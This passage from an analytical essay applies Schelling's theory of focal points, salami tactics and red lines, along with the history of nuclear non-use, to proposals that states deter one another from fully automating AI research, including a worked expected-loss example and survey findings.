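The reason may be that both sides could return to these limits after a breach, since the parallel stayed on maps and the Geneva rules stayed in print. The nuclear limit depends more on an unbroken record, which a single exception would end. Two governments that had written down a figure for automation could also return to it after a breach. It is less clear whether they would still believe each other, and a newly agreed figure would have no long record behind it.

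### Why the limit has to differ in kind

In Schelling's argument, a limit gets its authority from expectation, but this does not mean that two states could attach their expectations to any automation threshold, whether 80 per cent or 73. He says that the limits tacit bargaining can produce must differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree".

Schelling's reasoning is clearest in the case of a bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent of something. If he drops to 50, he can make a stand there, because an even split is an obvious place to stop. If he drops to 49, his opponent will assume that he will keep conceding. The one point matters little in itself, but at 49 he cannot explain why he would refuse 48. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can make a stand there because their enemy expects them to defend it. If they fall back any further, there is no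 other place where anyone expects them to stop.

The table sets some of his examples beside the alternatives that he thought would not work.

| What the sides must limit | A limit that stands out | Alternatives without a clear stopping place |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | None at all | Only against soldiers, only for defence, only after a warning |
| Nuclear weapons | None at all | Only up to a certain size, only on certain targets |
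| Help for an ally at war | Equipment but no troops | A limited number of ground troops |
| Territory held by the Chinese Nationalists | The island of Taiwan | Part of the island, or a strip of the mainland |
| Shares of a sum | 50 per cent | 49 per cent |

By 1960, nuclear weapons came in a rather continuous range of sizes, and armies could deliver them in many ways against many kinds of target. Governments could technically draw the line anywhere, and Schelling thought this was a problem because no size of weapon or number of miles was so much more plausible than the others that both sides would expect it. "Legalistic limits have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous," he writes. In *Arms and Influence* he makes the same point by asking why a side that had allowed itself ten nuclear weapons should not use eleven, or twenty.

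Schelling says his concern is that crossing a limit must be a dramatic act that both sides see as a breach. A clear limit is also easier to monitor and easier for a government to make its own commanders obey, but his argument does not mainly depend on these advantages. Even two governments with perfect information about each other's arsenals would have no reason to expect a limit of ten rather than eleven.

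Schelling agrees with the critics of automation thresholds on this point. He concludes that enemies will do better to look for a limit outside the range, such as no use at all. His argument therefore supports a line that stands out, but does not directly support a tacit limit of 80 per cent. It also leaves open whether the automation of research has a line that stands out.

The required difference in kind need not be physical. Schelling counts the 38th parallel among the lines that can serve as limits, although the soil there is no different from the soil a mile away and latitude is continuous. He says that even the international date line might do if nothing better were available. Lines of latitude are on everybody's map, and the 38th had been a boundary since 1945. A number on a scale can therefore differ in kind from its neighbours because of its history.

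A difference in kind is also not enough to make a limit hold. A rule that allows gas only against soldiers differs in kind from one that allows it only after a warning, but both fail because several such rules are about equally reasonable. A single prominent number might do better than one of a dozen qualitative rules, although Schelling does not go that far.

The sides also have to accept whatever limit stands out, even if it favours one of them or inconveniences both, because it may be the only one on which their expectations can meet. This is hard for a state that is falling behind, and the experiments with unequal prizes suggest that many players will refuse. Schelling's soldiers and diplomats have a stronger incentive to accept, because they could lose far more than a few dollars if they fail to agree.

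### Numbers in explicit bargains

Schelling observed that negotiators who can talk to each other prefer simple numbers, and that a salesman whose lowest price for a car is $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. When governments discussed how to fund the United Nations relief agency set up during the Second World War, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of each country's gross national product. Schelling called this the simplest formula and the roundest number conceivable. The United States also preferred it, so power may have contributed as much as roundness.

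Precedent can have the same effect. Schelling thought that negotiators often lose the will to bargain when there is a conspicuous precedent. Within a few years of the war, a number of Middle Eastern oil agreements settled on an equal split of royalties. One strike settlement often sets the pattern for the next, even when the circumstances differ.

One of Schelling's puzzles shows how an outside suggestion can lead people to agree on a number. Someone loses $16, and another person finds it. The owner offers a reward of $2, the finder demands half, and they will lose all the money unless they separately write down compatible claims. A respected mediator then proposes that the owner take $11 and the finder $5. All 15 people who answered, eight as owners and seven as finders, wrote the mediator's figures. Without the mediator, they would have had no particular reason to choose $5. The sample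 was tiny and the stakes were imaginary, but the result suggests that rivals could converge on an unremarkable figure if someone they both listened to proposed it.

Talking therefore relaxes the condition on tacit limits but does not remove it. In a passage reproduced by Isegoria, Schelling says that, with enough time and enough lawyers, the two sides could have negotiated a line across Korea almost anywhere and in any shape. The 1953 armistice supports this to some extent, since its line follows the final front and crosses the 38th parallel at an angle. But negotiators also face too many possible compromises and wordings, so they too benefit from a standard form. Once they have agreed on a figure, they still need to resist the next small concession. A treaty could specify 73 per cent automation as easily as 80, but a government that had agreed to move from 73 to 74 would struggle to explain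 why it would go no further.

### A test on borders

Schelling's evidence consists of selected cases and informal puzzles. Borders offer a more systematic test, because governments have drawn many of them and some have lasted much better than others. If limits depend on shared expectations, a new border should be more peaceful when it follows a line that people on both sides already know, even if that line makes little practical sense.

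Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on international borders created in the twentieth century by secession, partition or the use of force. They suggest that states choosing a border must reach a bargain now, and that people on both sides must then coordinate their behaviour around it for years. An earlier administrative frontier, such as the boundary between two provinces of one country, can help with both. When Czechoslovakia broke up in 1993, for example, the boundary between its Czech and Slovak republics became an international border.

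The study found that new borders mostly follow such frontiers, not the distribution of national groups or the terrain easiest to defend. Borders that follow them have fewer territorial disputes later, and the disputes that do arise are much less likely to lead to a militarised confrontation.

These results fit Schelling's theory well. An old provincial line may have had little to recommend it except that everyone knew where it was, while a mountain ridge has an obvious military use. If physical differences gave borders their authority, one would expect states to favour the ridge. The findings on later disputes also compare lines of different kinds, whereas Schelling's examples show only that a conspicuous line held.

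They do not prove that expectation is the cause, because nobody assigned the borders at random. States that part on good terms may find it easier to accept an existing line, and might have stayed at peace with a different one. Courts, land registers and police forces also already stop at an administrative frontier, so moving it is disruptive for reasons that have little to do with salience. A newly invented automation threshold would have no such institutions built around it.

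Familiar boundaries do not always prevent war either. Russia and Ukraine inherited the boundary between two Soviet republics, and Russia invaded across it. In Croatia and Bosnia, armies fought for years across the boundaries of the former Yugoslav republics, but those boundaries are the international borders today. Like the 38th parallel, they provided a line to return to after the fighting.

### Soldiers, historians and the Berlin memorandum

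Schelling's theory requires enemies to see themselves as partners in a bargain, and the people who fight wars often do not. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, reports that military professionals are uncomfortable with this idea. They think soldiers fight an enemy rather than bargain with him, and they dislike being told that coercion needs his cooperation. If so, a political leader may read a limit into the other side's actions while the generals on both sides see only a temporary shortage of targets. Schelling answered in *Arms and Influence* that soldiers have long kept prisoners alive, partly so that the enemy will do the same, and have let each other collect the dead. This shows that they know how to cooperate with an enemy, even if they don't call it bargaining.

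Historians have criticised how Schelling and his colleagues used history. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, argues that they exaggerated the danger of wars that nobody wants because they misread the origins of the two world wars. They saw Pearl Harbor as an attack out of nowhere and 1914 as a war that military timetables forced on politicians, while most historians now explain the First World War by deliberate political choices. Gavin is criticising the theory of stable deterrence, and his argument does not directly apply to the theory of limits, but it suggests a similar doubt about Korea. The war may have stayed limited because of what Washington, Moscow and Beijing wanted, with rivers and parallels playing a minor part.

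Gavin also describes a memorandum that Schelling wrote in July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, which the Western powers could not defend with conventional forces. Schelling advised President Kennedy that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to win the battle. In his view, the difference between using one weapon, a dozen or a hundred would lie in what each side took it to mean. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, thought this was foolish because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it would be better to strike first with everything.

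Nitze's complaint closely resembles Schelling's own argument that nobody who has used ten nuclear weapons can explain why they should not use eleven. The memorandum relies on differences of degree to send a message, and *The Strategy of Conflict* gives reasons to think the enemy would misread them. Schelling could reply that a demonstration is meant to be frightening, and that it is frightening because there is no obvious stopping place. This may explain how such a strike would put pressure on the Soviet Union, but not how the exchange would end.

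Something similar happened with conventional weapons in Vietnam. Gavin traces the Johnson administration's bombing of the North partly to Schelling's ideas, by way of Schelling's friend John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. The planners intended gradual increases in the bombing to persuade Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but they did not. The failure has many other explanations, including that the war mattered much more to North Vietnam than to the United States. Still, it is a poor precedent for the idea that a state could respond to each small rise in a rival's automation with a slightly larger act of sabotage and expect the rival to understand where to stop.

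## Why a conventional line can make a threat credible

In Schelling's limited wars, each side wanted some limit and so had a reason to look for one. A state facing a deterrent threat would rather have no limit. It wants to keep automating, and it stops only if it expects someone to make continuing worse for it than stopping.

A threat differs from a shared limit, but in both cases the two states have some interests in common. If one state attacked the other's datacentre, the attacker would risk a war and the victim would lose its project. Both would therefore prefer the state running the project to stop just short of the point that provokes an attack. They want that point in different places, like players in a game with unequal prizes, but both lose if they misjudge it. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, also expects the United States and China each to make threats and to face them, so each would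 get some restraint from the other in exchange for its own.

A convention can therefore help both states know where the trigger is. It is harder to see how a convention could give the defender (the state making the threat) a reason to act when its rival goes one small step further.

### Salami tactics

A rival that advances one small step at a time is using salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the phrase to Hungary in the late 1940s. The Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his opponents by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, which he compared to slices of salami.

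Each slice is a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent. The defender must accept the change or risk starting a fight over it. According to the article's model, a rational defender accepts the change if responding would do the defender more harm than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent.

The American acquisition of Florida from Spain shows how this works. President Madison annexed the area around Baton Rouge in 1810, after a rebellion his agent had encouraged, and took Mobile in 1813. General Andrew Jackson seized most of the remaining Spanish forts in 1818, and Spain ceded Florida by treaty the next year. Its empire was collapsing, and none of these places was worth a war. In return, Spanish negotiators wanted a border that was "natural and clearly defined", and the United States gave up its claim to Texas. Six years later John Quincy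 Adams, who had negotiated the treaty, told his envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the border further into Texas.

The article finds that salami tactics are most attractive when the defender has much to lose by responding, the change is hard to reverse, each step has little downside for the challenger, the defender's fears about the future are easy to calm, and further gains are possible. Automated research seems to meet all five conditions. Bombing datacentres could start a war, and researchers would still know how to build the better algorithms they had found. Each step benefits the company that takes it, because automating more of its research lets it get more research done. A government can say that private firms are only improving their software, and this will often be true. Each step also makes the next one easier.

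Some states go ahead even when they expect punishment, because the gains are large and nobody is likely to reverse them. *Salami Tactics* explains Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea this way, since sanctions were almost certain. A credible threat can therefore still fail if the punishment is too mild.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival's automation rises in steps of five percentage points, and each step reduces the defender's security by 1 unit. Responding is as bad for the defender as losing 8 units, but it stops the advance, including the step under way. The rival is at 50 per cent and about to move to 55, so ten steps remain. For simplicity, assume it will either stop at 55 or continue to 100.

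Let *p* be the chance that it goes all the way if the defender does nothing. The expected cost of inaction is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 10 = 1 + 9*p*.

If *p* is 0.5, the defender loses 5.5 by waiting and 8 by responding, so it waits. If *p* is 0.9, the loss from waiting rises to 9.1, so it responds. The two losses are equal when 1 + 9*p* = 8, so the break-even chance is 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

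The step from 50 to 55 does the same damage in both cases. The defender's decision depends on what it expects to happen next, so it can make sense to accept a loss of 8 to prevent a step that by itself causes a loss of 1.

The defender's position gets worse as the rival advances, because fewer losses remain to prevent.

| Automation so far | Steps left | Loss if the rival goes all the way | Break-even chance |
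|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 78% |
| 55% | 9 | 9 | 88% |
| 60% | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 65% | 7 | 7 | None is high enough |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | None is high enough |

A defender that waits for certainty may no longer have any reason to act once it is certain. Waiting is still tempting, because if the defender can let one step pass and respond to the next, it will learn which kind of rival it faces, with a loss of 1 + 8*p*. This option raises the break-even chance at 50 per cent from 7/9 to 7/8.

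### How a recognised line changes the estimate

A recognised line can raise the defender's estimate of *p* when the rival crosses it, even if it marks no physical difference.

Suppose the defender thinks it equally likely that its rival is ambitious and wants full automation, or is limited and wants only a little more than it has. At an unmarked point, both kinds of rival would take the next step, so the step reveals nothing and *p* stays at 0.5. Now suppose that both governments recognise 50 per cent as the line. A limited rival has little to gain by crossing it and could lose its project, so perhaps only one in ten would do so. An ambitious rival has to cross it to get what it wants, and perhaps nine in ten would. If the defender then sees a crossing, the chance that the rival is ambitious is

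(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Inaction now costs 9.1, and the defender responds. The rival can do the same arithmetic, which is why it should believe the threat.

Crossing a line can also raise *p* by changing what the rival expects. If the defender does nothing when the rival crosses a line that both sides recognised, the rival will doubt that the defender would defend any other line, and even a limited rival may decide to go further. President Kennedy reasoned this way in the Cuban Missile Crisis. In September 1962 he publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. American aircraft then photographed missiles there, and Kennedy met his advisers on 16 October. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, doubted that the missiles changed the strategic balance. Kennedy said that he should perhaps have declared a month earlier that the United States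 didn't care. But he thought the risks would increase if the Soviets went ahead after his warning and he did nothing.

The argument is circular, as arguments about conventions tend to be. A crossing is evidence of ambition only because rivals with limited aims avoid the line, and they avoid it only because they expect a response. If nobody expects a response, these rivals will cross as readily as ambitious ones, and the defender will be right to treat the crossing as just another step. Either pattern can sustain itself once it exists, so announcing a line may not be enough to make rivals start expecting a response.

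Poor intelligence also weakens the inference. Suppose the defender's spies notice every crossing but also report a false one in a fifth of the cases where the rival has stayed below the line. One report in six is then false, the expected loss from ignoring a report falls to about 7.6, and the defender goes back to waiting.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to relying on lines at all. He argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line, and that they showed the same preference for tangible indicators that had distracted Cold War debates from Soviet goals. In the example, too, the defender's main problem is finding out what its rival wants. But governments rarely know this directly, and a rival's willingness to cross a recognised line is one of the better clues they can get. Lebovic's criticism applies more to a defender that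 cares about the line for its own sake.

### Why a line at the end is different

At 95 per cent only one step remains. The defender loses 1 by doing nothing and 8 by responding, whatever it believes about its rival, so its threat is not credible. Universal recognition of the line would not change this, because the rival has no further steps to take after that one. This is awkward for MAIM, because its main example of a red line, fully automated research, is at the very end of the scale.

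The threat would be credible if the last step itself caused a large loss. Suppose the defender loses 20 when automation goes from 95 to 100 per cent, because AI systems can then improve themselves at machine speed. It would accept a loss of 8 to prevent that step. But the line would then be a natural boundary, worth defending even if no one had agreed on it, and convention would add little except a clearer signal.

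A large loss at the end, however, makes earlier conventional lines easier to defend. At 80 per cent, four steps remain. If each brings a loss of 1, the defender never responds. If the last brings a loss of 20 instead, the four steps together bring a loss of 23, and the expected loss from inaction is 1 + 22*p*, where *p* is the chance that the other three steps follow the first. The defender then does better to respond if *p* is above 32 per cent. Suppose it would put *p* at 20 per cent after an ordinary step and 50 per cent after the crossing of a recognised line. Its expected loss from inaction would be 5.4 in the first case and 12 in the second, so it would respond only in the second.

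The defender has a motive to act because of the danger at the end, and the convention settles the point at which it acts. This is probably the best version of the reply to the arbitrariness objection. It is consistent with 80 per cent being no different in itself from 79, but it works only if there is something harmful further along. If the harm from automation rises evenly all the way, only an early line can support a threat, while most of the harm is still to come.

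The example also assumes that responding stops the advance, which Abecassis doubts. He estimates that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows progress but does not stop it. If a response in the original example succeeded only half the time, it would save 4.55 on average when *p* is 0.9 but still cost 8, so even a recognised line would not make the threat credible.

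Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its datacentres, which would leave less for research. If it also refused inspections and ignored smaller acts of sabotage, other states would have ample confirmation of its intentions. In the example, these acts would raise *p* as crossing a line would, and some would be easier to see than a change in the percentage of research that AI systems perform.

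### How challengers get round red lines

Altman tests the idea that states look for ways around each other's red lines. In his 2015 thesis, he describes a crisis as a contest in which one side tries to take what it can without openly firing on the other, while its opponent sets red lines to stop it. In the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, for example, Soviet forces closed the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, which left the Soviets to decide whether to shoot down the aircraft.

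*Salami Tactics* reports Altman's later finding that, since the First World War, states have made about nine territorial gains in this way for every one they obtained by threats. This doesn't show that such grabs usually succeed, or that great powers often risk them over something vital. As an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, points out, most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains, whereas an AI project might decide the balance of power.

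Altman argues that four weaknesses make a red line especially vulnerable. The struggle against the spread of nuclear weapons provides an example of each.

| Weakness | What the challenger can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary: nothing sets the line apart from nearby points | Go slightly past it | In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan not to enrich uranium beyond 5 per cent. Pakistan did so, and American aid continued until 1990. |
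| Imprecise: the sides can interpret it differently | Choose the convenient meaning | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador told American officials that an untested, unadvertised device would not count. |
| Incomplete: another route leads to the same result | Take the other route | In the 1970s the United States pressed France not to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan made its bomb material by enriching uranium. |
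| Unverifiable: the defender cannot see a breach | Cross it in secret | Syria built a reactor inside a disguised building, which Israel discovered and bombed in 2007. |

Arbitrariness appears on this list, which supports the critics of automation thresholds, and the Pakistani limit closely resembles the thresholds they criticize. A president set a limit of 5 per cent, Pakistan exceeded it, and he had stronger reasons to keep Pakistan as an ally against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan than to enforce the limit. But the limit had no history behind it, and Pakistan had not accepted it. The case shows that one state cannot easily create a red line by naming a figure, but it is weaker evidence about a figure that both sides already treat as the limit.

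Altman's finding that two-thirds of land grabs targeted a grey area is also mainly about unclear lines. A surveyed border across an empty plain is clear, even though the soil is the same on both sides. An automation threshold could easily have the other three weaknesses. The two states might measure the share of automated work differently, a laboratory could keep a few people nominally in charge, and a rival might not be able to see inside the laboratory.

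Repeated slicing is less common than people fear. Altman's data on territorial gains since 1918 contain only about seven sets of cases that resemble it, including Germany in the 1930s, the border between India and China, and the Spratly Islands. Most states that seized a piece of land did not go on to seize more. A defender who treated every small grab as the start of a conquest would therefore usually have been wrong, which is a reason to start with a low estimate of *p* and to doubt threats over small steps. Automation may be different, because companies have a commercial reason to take the next step whatever their government intends.

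One way to defend a line is to make it impossible to cross without a conspicuous act. A presentation on faits accomplis from NSI (2018), an American research company, calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and tripwires often the best tool. A tripwire is a small force that an invader would have to attack in order to advance, like the Western garrisons in Berlin. The garrisons could not have held the city, but killing their soldiers would have been much more serious than occupying a few streets. The presentation warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation. Foreign inspectors living at a datacentre might serve a similar purpose, since a government would have to expel or deceive them before crossing the line.

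### Whether the line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line declared in advance. They see deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, which states can also do through continuing communication and deliberate ambiguity. Their main example is cyberwarfare, where American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure. No one has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

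They also point to the law, where deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain behaviour. Tax law, which rarely uses such words, is in their view particularly fragile. They propose that states begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through detailed talks. If talks fail, early acts of sabotage would show the rival that it has gone too far.

Abecassis's earlier point about small increments counts against this, since vagueness makes it even harder to say that a rival has crossed the line. In the worked example, a recognised line helps because one step raises *p* sharply. If the line lies somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent, each step in that range is only slightly more alarming than the last, and the defender may never act.

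Neither of Hendrycks and Khoja's comparisons removes this difficulty. A national blackout is sudden and does enormous damage, so nobody needs a convention to notice it, while smaller intrusions go on all the time. The grid may also have survived because no capable state has yet had enough reason to attack it. In law, "reasonable" works largely because a court can decide what it meant in a particular case, but two rival states have no court whose decision would bind them both and guide the next case.

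Still, a precise line has a drawback. A rival that knows the line is at 80 per cent can safely go to 79. If it is unsure, it may stop much earlier. Suppose each step gains the rival 1 unit and has a one in six chance of provoking an attack. If the attack would do 12 units of damage, the expected loss from a step is 2, so the rival stops. If it would do only 3, the expected loss is 0.5 and the rival continues. Ambiguity therefore suits threats of disaster, such as nuclear retaliation, better than threats of delay, which may be all that sabotage can achieve.

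A state can also be clear about the forbidden act and vague about the response. Kennedy's warning of September 1962 specified offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but said only that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviets deployed them. This keeps the line recognisable without committing the defender to a particular attack. The warning did not prevent the deployment, which Moscow had already decided on, but it made the deployment an obvious breach once the missiles were discovered. Governments drew eleven red lines during the crisis, often combining a clear demand with vague consequences. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warn that an adversary can ignore public red lines, but conclude that states should not abandon them altogether.

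Iran's nuclear programme has faced both vague and precise red lines. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote the American envoy Robert Malley, who said in 2021 that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". This vague threat did not stop Iran from accumulating highly enriched uranium. Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025, when Israel and the United States responded by bombing its nuclear sites.

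Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had drawn a more precise line at the United Nations in September 2012, in red marker across a cartoon bomb. Iran was not to accumulate enough 20 per cent enriched uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. Over the following year Iran converted part of its stock into another form and stayed below that amount, though it may have had other reasons, since it was under heavy sanctions and negotiating over its programme. It also installed faster centrifuges, which the line did not cover and which would shorten the time it needed to make a bomb. Similarly, a state could stop at an agreed level of automation and keep building the datacentres it would need to automate the rest.

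## Nuclear non-use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Schelling's claim that this restraint is a convention has three implications that can be checked against history. Some nuclear weapons should be much like some conventional ones, the line between the two kinds should have formed through what governments came to expect of each other, and restraint should have held even when retaliation was unlikely and a nuclear strike would have been useful.

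### How far the weapons overlap

The table compares the explosive yields of some conventional and nuclear weapons.

| Weapon | Type | Yield in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Slam, Britain's largest bomb of the Second World War | Conventional | About 6.5 |
| MOAB, an American bomb | Conventional | About 11 |
| Davy Crockett, an American infantry weapon of the 1960s | Nuclear | 10 to 20 |
| Russian bomb tested in 2007 | Conventional | 44, according to Russia |
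| B61-12, a current American bomb, at its lowest setting | Nuclear | 300 |
| Hiroshima bomb | Nuclear | About 15,000 |
| Minuteman III missile warhead | Nuclear | 300,000 |

In April 2017 the United States dropped a MOAB, a large conventional bomb, on Islamic State tunnels in eastern Afghanistan. The attack made headlines for a few days but had little other effect. A Davy Crockett nuclear warhead fired at the same tunnels would have produced an explosion of about the same size, but it would have been the first nuclear attack since Nagasaki.

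The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed about 23 kilograms and would have killed mainly by radiation, while a MOAB weighs nearly ten tonnes. The overlap in yield between nuclear and conventional weapons is also narrow. Even at its lowest setting, the B61-12 is about 27 times as powerful as a MOAB, and the Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful. The line therefore marks a very large difference in effect for nearly all nuclear weapons, and it depends mostly on how people classify them for only a few small ones.

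### The attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

Few Americans thought in 1945 that their country had crossed a line. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, reports that about 86 per cent of those surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The air force saw the bomb as an addition to the bombing of cities, in which a single raid on Tokyo had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. Some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb hoped that public opinion would rule it out, as it had apparently ruled out poison gas during the war.

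President Truman treated the bomb as different from other weapons, putting it in the custody of a civilian agency and reserving for himself the decision to use it. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction".

The Eisenhower administration tried to erase the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. Small nuclear weapons seemed cheaper than large armies, and a threat to use them would be more believable if they counted as ordinary. In February 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he said they must somehow "remove the taboo", and later that month Eisenhower approved a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".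 NATO adopted plans to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by the Chinese Nationalists, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

The effort failed. Dulles conceded in May 1957 that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and he worried that using them would make the United States look like "a ruthless military power". The next year Eisenhower told advisers eager for new weapons tests that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons. By then fear of radioactive fallout had helped create a protest movement across North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union also encouraged opposition to nuclear weapons, partly to discredit the American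 arsenal.

This episode is good evidence that the line depended on expectations. The government with the strongest nuclear forces wanted small nuclear weapons to count as ordinary, bought many of them and wrote them into its war plans, but could not change how others saw them. Schelling remarks that tacit conventions can be harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds and not on paper. However, the administration never took the step most likely to break the convention, which was to use a small nuclear weapon against troops far from civilians. Schelling thought a Chinese invasion of Quemoy might have given Dulles the opportunity.

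### Nineteen years and after

In September 1964 President Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted NATO's commander to have more freedom to use small nuclear weapons. Johnson replied that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon". He said that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years" and that using one now would be a political decision of the gravest kind.

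Schelling was particularly impressed by Johnson's reference to nineteen years without nuclear use. Johnson spoke as if the nuclear powers had made an investment that a single explosion could destroy. That gives a government a reason for restraint that grows every year, whatever first caused the restraint. This reason can hardly have been the original cause, since Schelling did not recall anyone in Washington worrying much, early in the Korean War, about losing the chance to establish a tradition of non-use.

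The tradition survived several wars in which a nuclear state fought an opponent without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted failure in Vietnam, as did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Israel did not use nuclear weapons in 1973 against Egyptian troops who had crossed the Suez Canal, although there were no civilians nearby, and Britain did not use them against Argentina's navy in 1982. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, adds the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, both of which had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

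Soviet military spending also suggests that the expectation was mutual. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could remain non-nuclear, but they paid for aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs there. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling calls this arms control, even though the Soviet Union refused to admit taking part.

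In the United States, the line came to cover some explosions that would have harmed nobody. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously and without argument, as if the objections were obvious. Opponents of using nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours feared that people would get used to nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union continued such projects until 1988, so the aversion was not universal. President Carter also shelved the neutron bomb, which kills by radiation with relatively little blast, after critics argued that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war.

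### Convention or taboo

Tannenwald considers the line a taboo, meaning a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not just a pattern of non-use. She accepts that one might call a complete ban a focal point, since it is the clearest threshold against escalation. But she objects that focal points depend on culture, politics and who the parties are. In her account, protesters, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations played a large part in creating this one, against American resistance.

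This mostly adds to Schelling's theory, which already allows history to make an option stand out. The two accounts differ more clearly over a leader who could gain from a nuclear strike and expected no bad reaction to it. Such a leader would still have a reason to hold back if they believed in a taboo, but not if they were only following a convention. American leaders have included both kinds. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that if the United States had used nuclear weapons, it would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations. A convention needs only the kind of restraint shown by Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who by Tannenwald's account may not have shared Rusk's feeling but knew that other people's beliefs constrained them.

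The accounts also differ on what would happen after a breach. The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers the term "tradition of nonuse", based on prudence and concern about precedent, and he thinks a violation would easily disrupt it. Tannenwald argues that a taboo could survive, just as revelations of abuse by Catholic priests did not make people more tolerant of child abuse. Schelling thought nobody could know whether a new attack would horrify people as Hiroshima had, or succeed with few casualties and make nuclear weapons seem useful.

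### Prudence as an explanation

Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, as Schelling himself says. It is a less convincing explanation for nuclear non-use in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, although some of those countries had a nuclear ally that might have responded.

Nuclear weapons may also have had little military value in some of these wars. In a 1967 study for the Pentagon, Freeman Dyson and three other scientists concluded that using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam would give the United States no decisive advantage, and would do it serious harm if the enemy obtained some and used them in return. This explanation works well for guerrilla wars but less well for massed Chinese armies in Korea or Egyptian troops at Suez.

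*Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (Costlow 2023) lists other reasons why a nuclear state might hold back against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Other countries might enter the war, allies might withdraw their support, and hostile states might build bombs of their own. Costlow also lists moral objections but doubts they would matter much in Russia or China.

Most of these explanations for restraint themselves depend on a convention. Allies might abandon a government for setting off an 11-ton nuclear bomb, but they would hardly do so over an equally powerful conventional one. Because they treat the two weapons differently, a prudent leader who holds back for fear of losing them is following a convention. Retaliation in kind and a lack of suitable targets are reasons that do not depend on a convention, and they probably explain much of the record. Several reasons for restraint were usually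 present together, so it is not possible to tell from the history how much each contributed.

### What the public would approve

Survey experiments can vary one reason at a time in hypothetical wars. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory building a nuclear bomb. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional weapons, and the researchers varied the conventional strike's chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

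In a survey for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a ground war against Iran that the United States would eventually win after losing 20,000 more soldiers. The alternative was to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill two million.

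Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave 2,957 Americans versions of this scenario in autumn 2024, varying the number of soldiers at risk. About one in seven preferred the nuclear strike when the story did not mention American deaths, and more than a fifth preferred it when it would save 100 soldiers. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 36 per cent supported one that would kill two million. Support seems to have been lower than in 2017, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the participants were paid volunteers whom the researchers had balanced by party.

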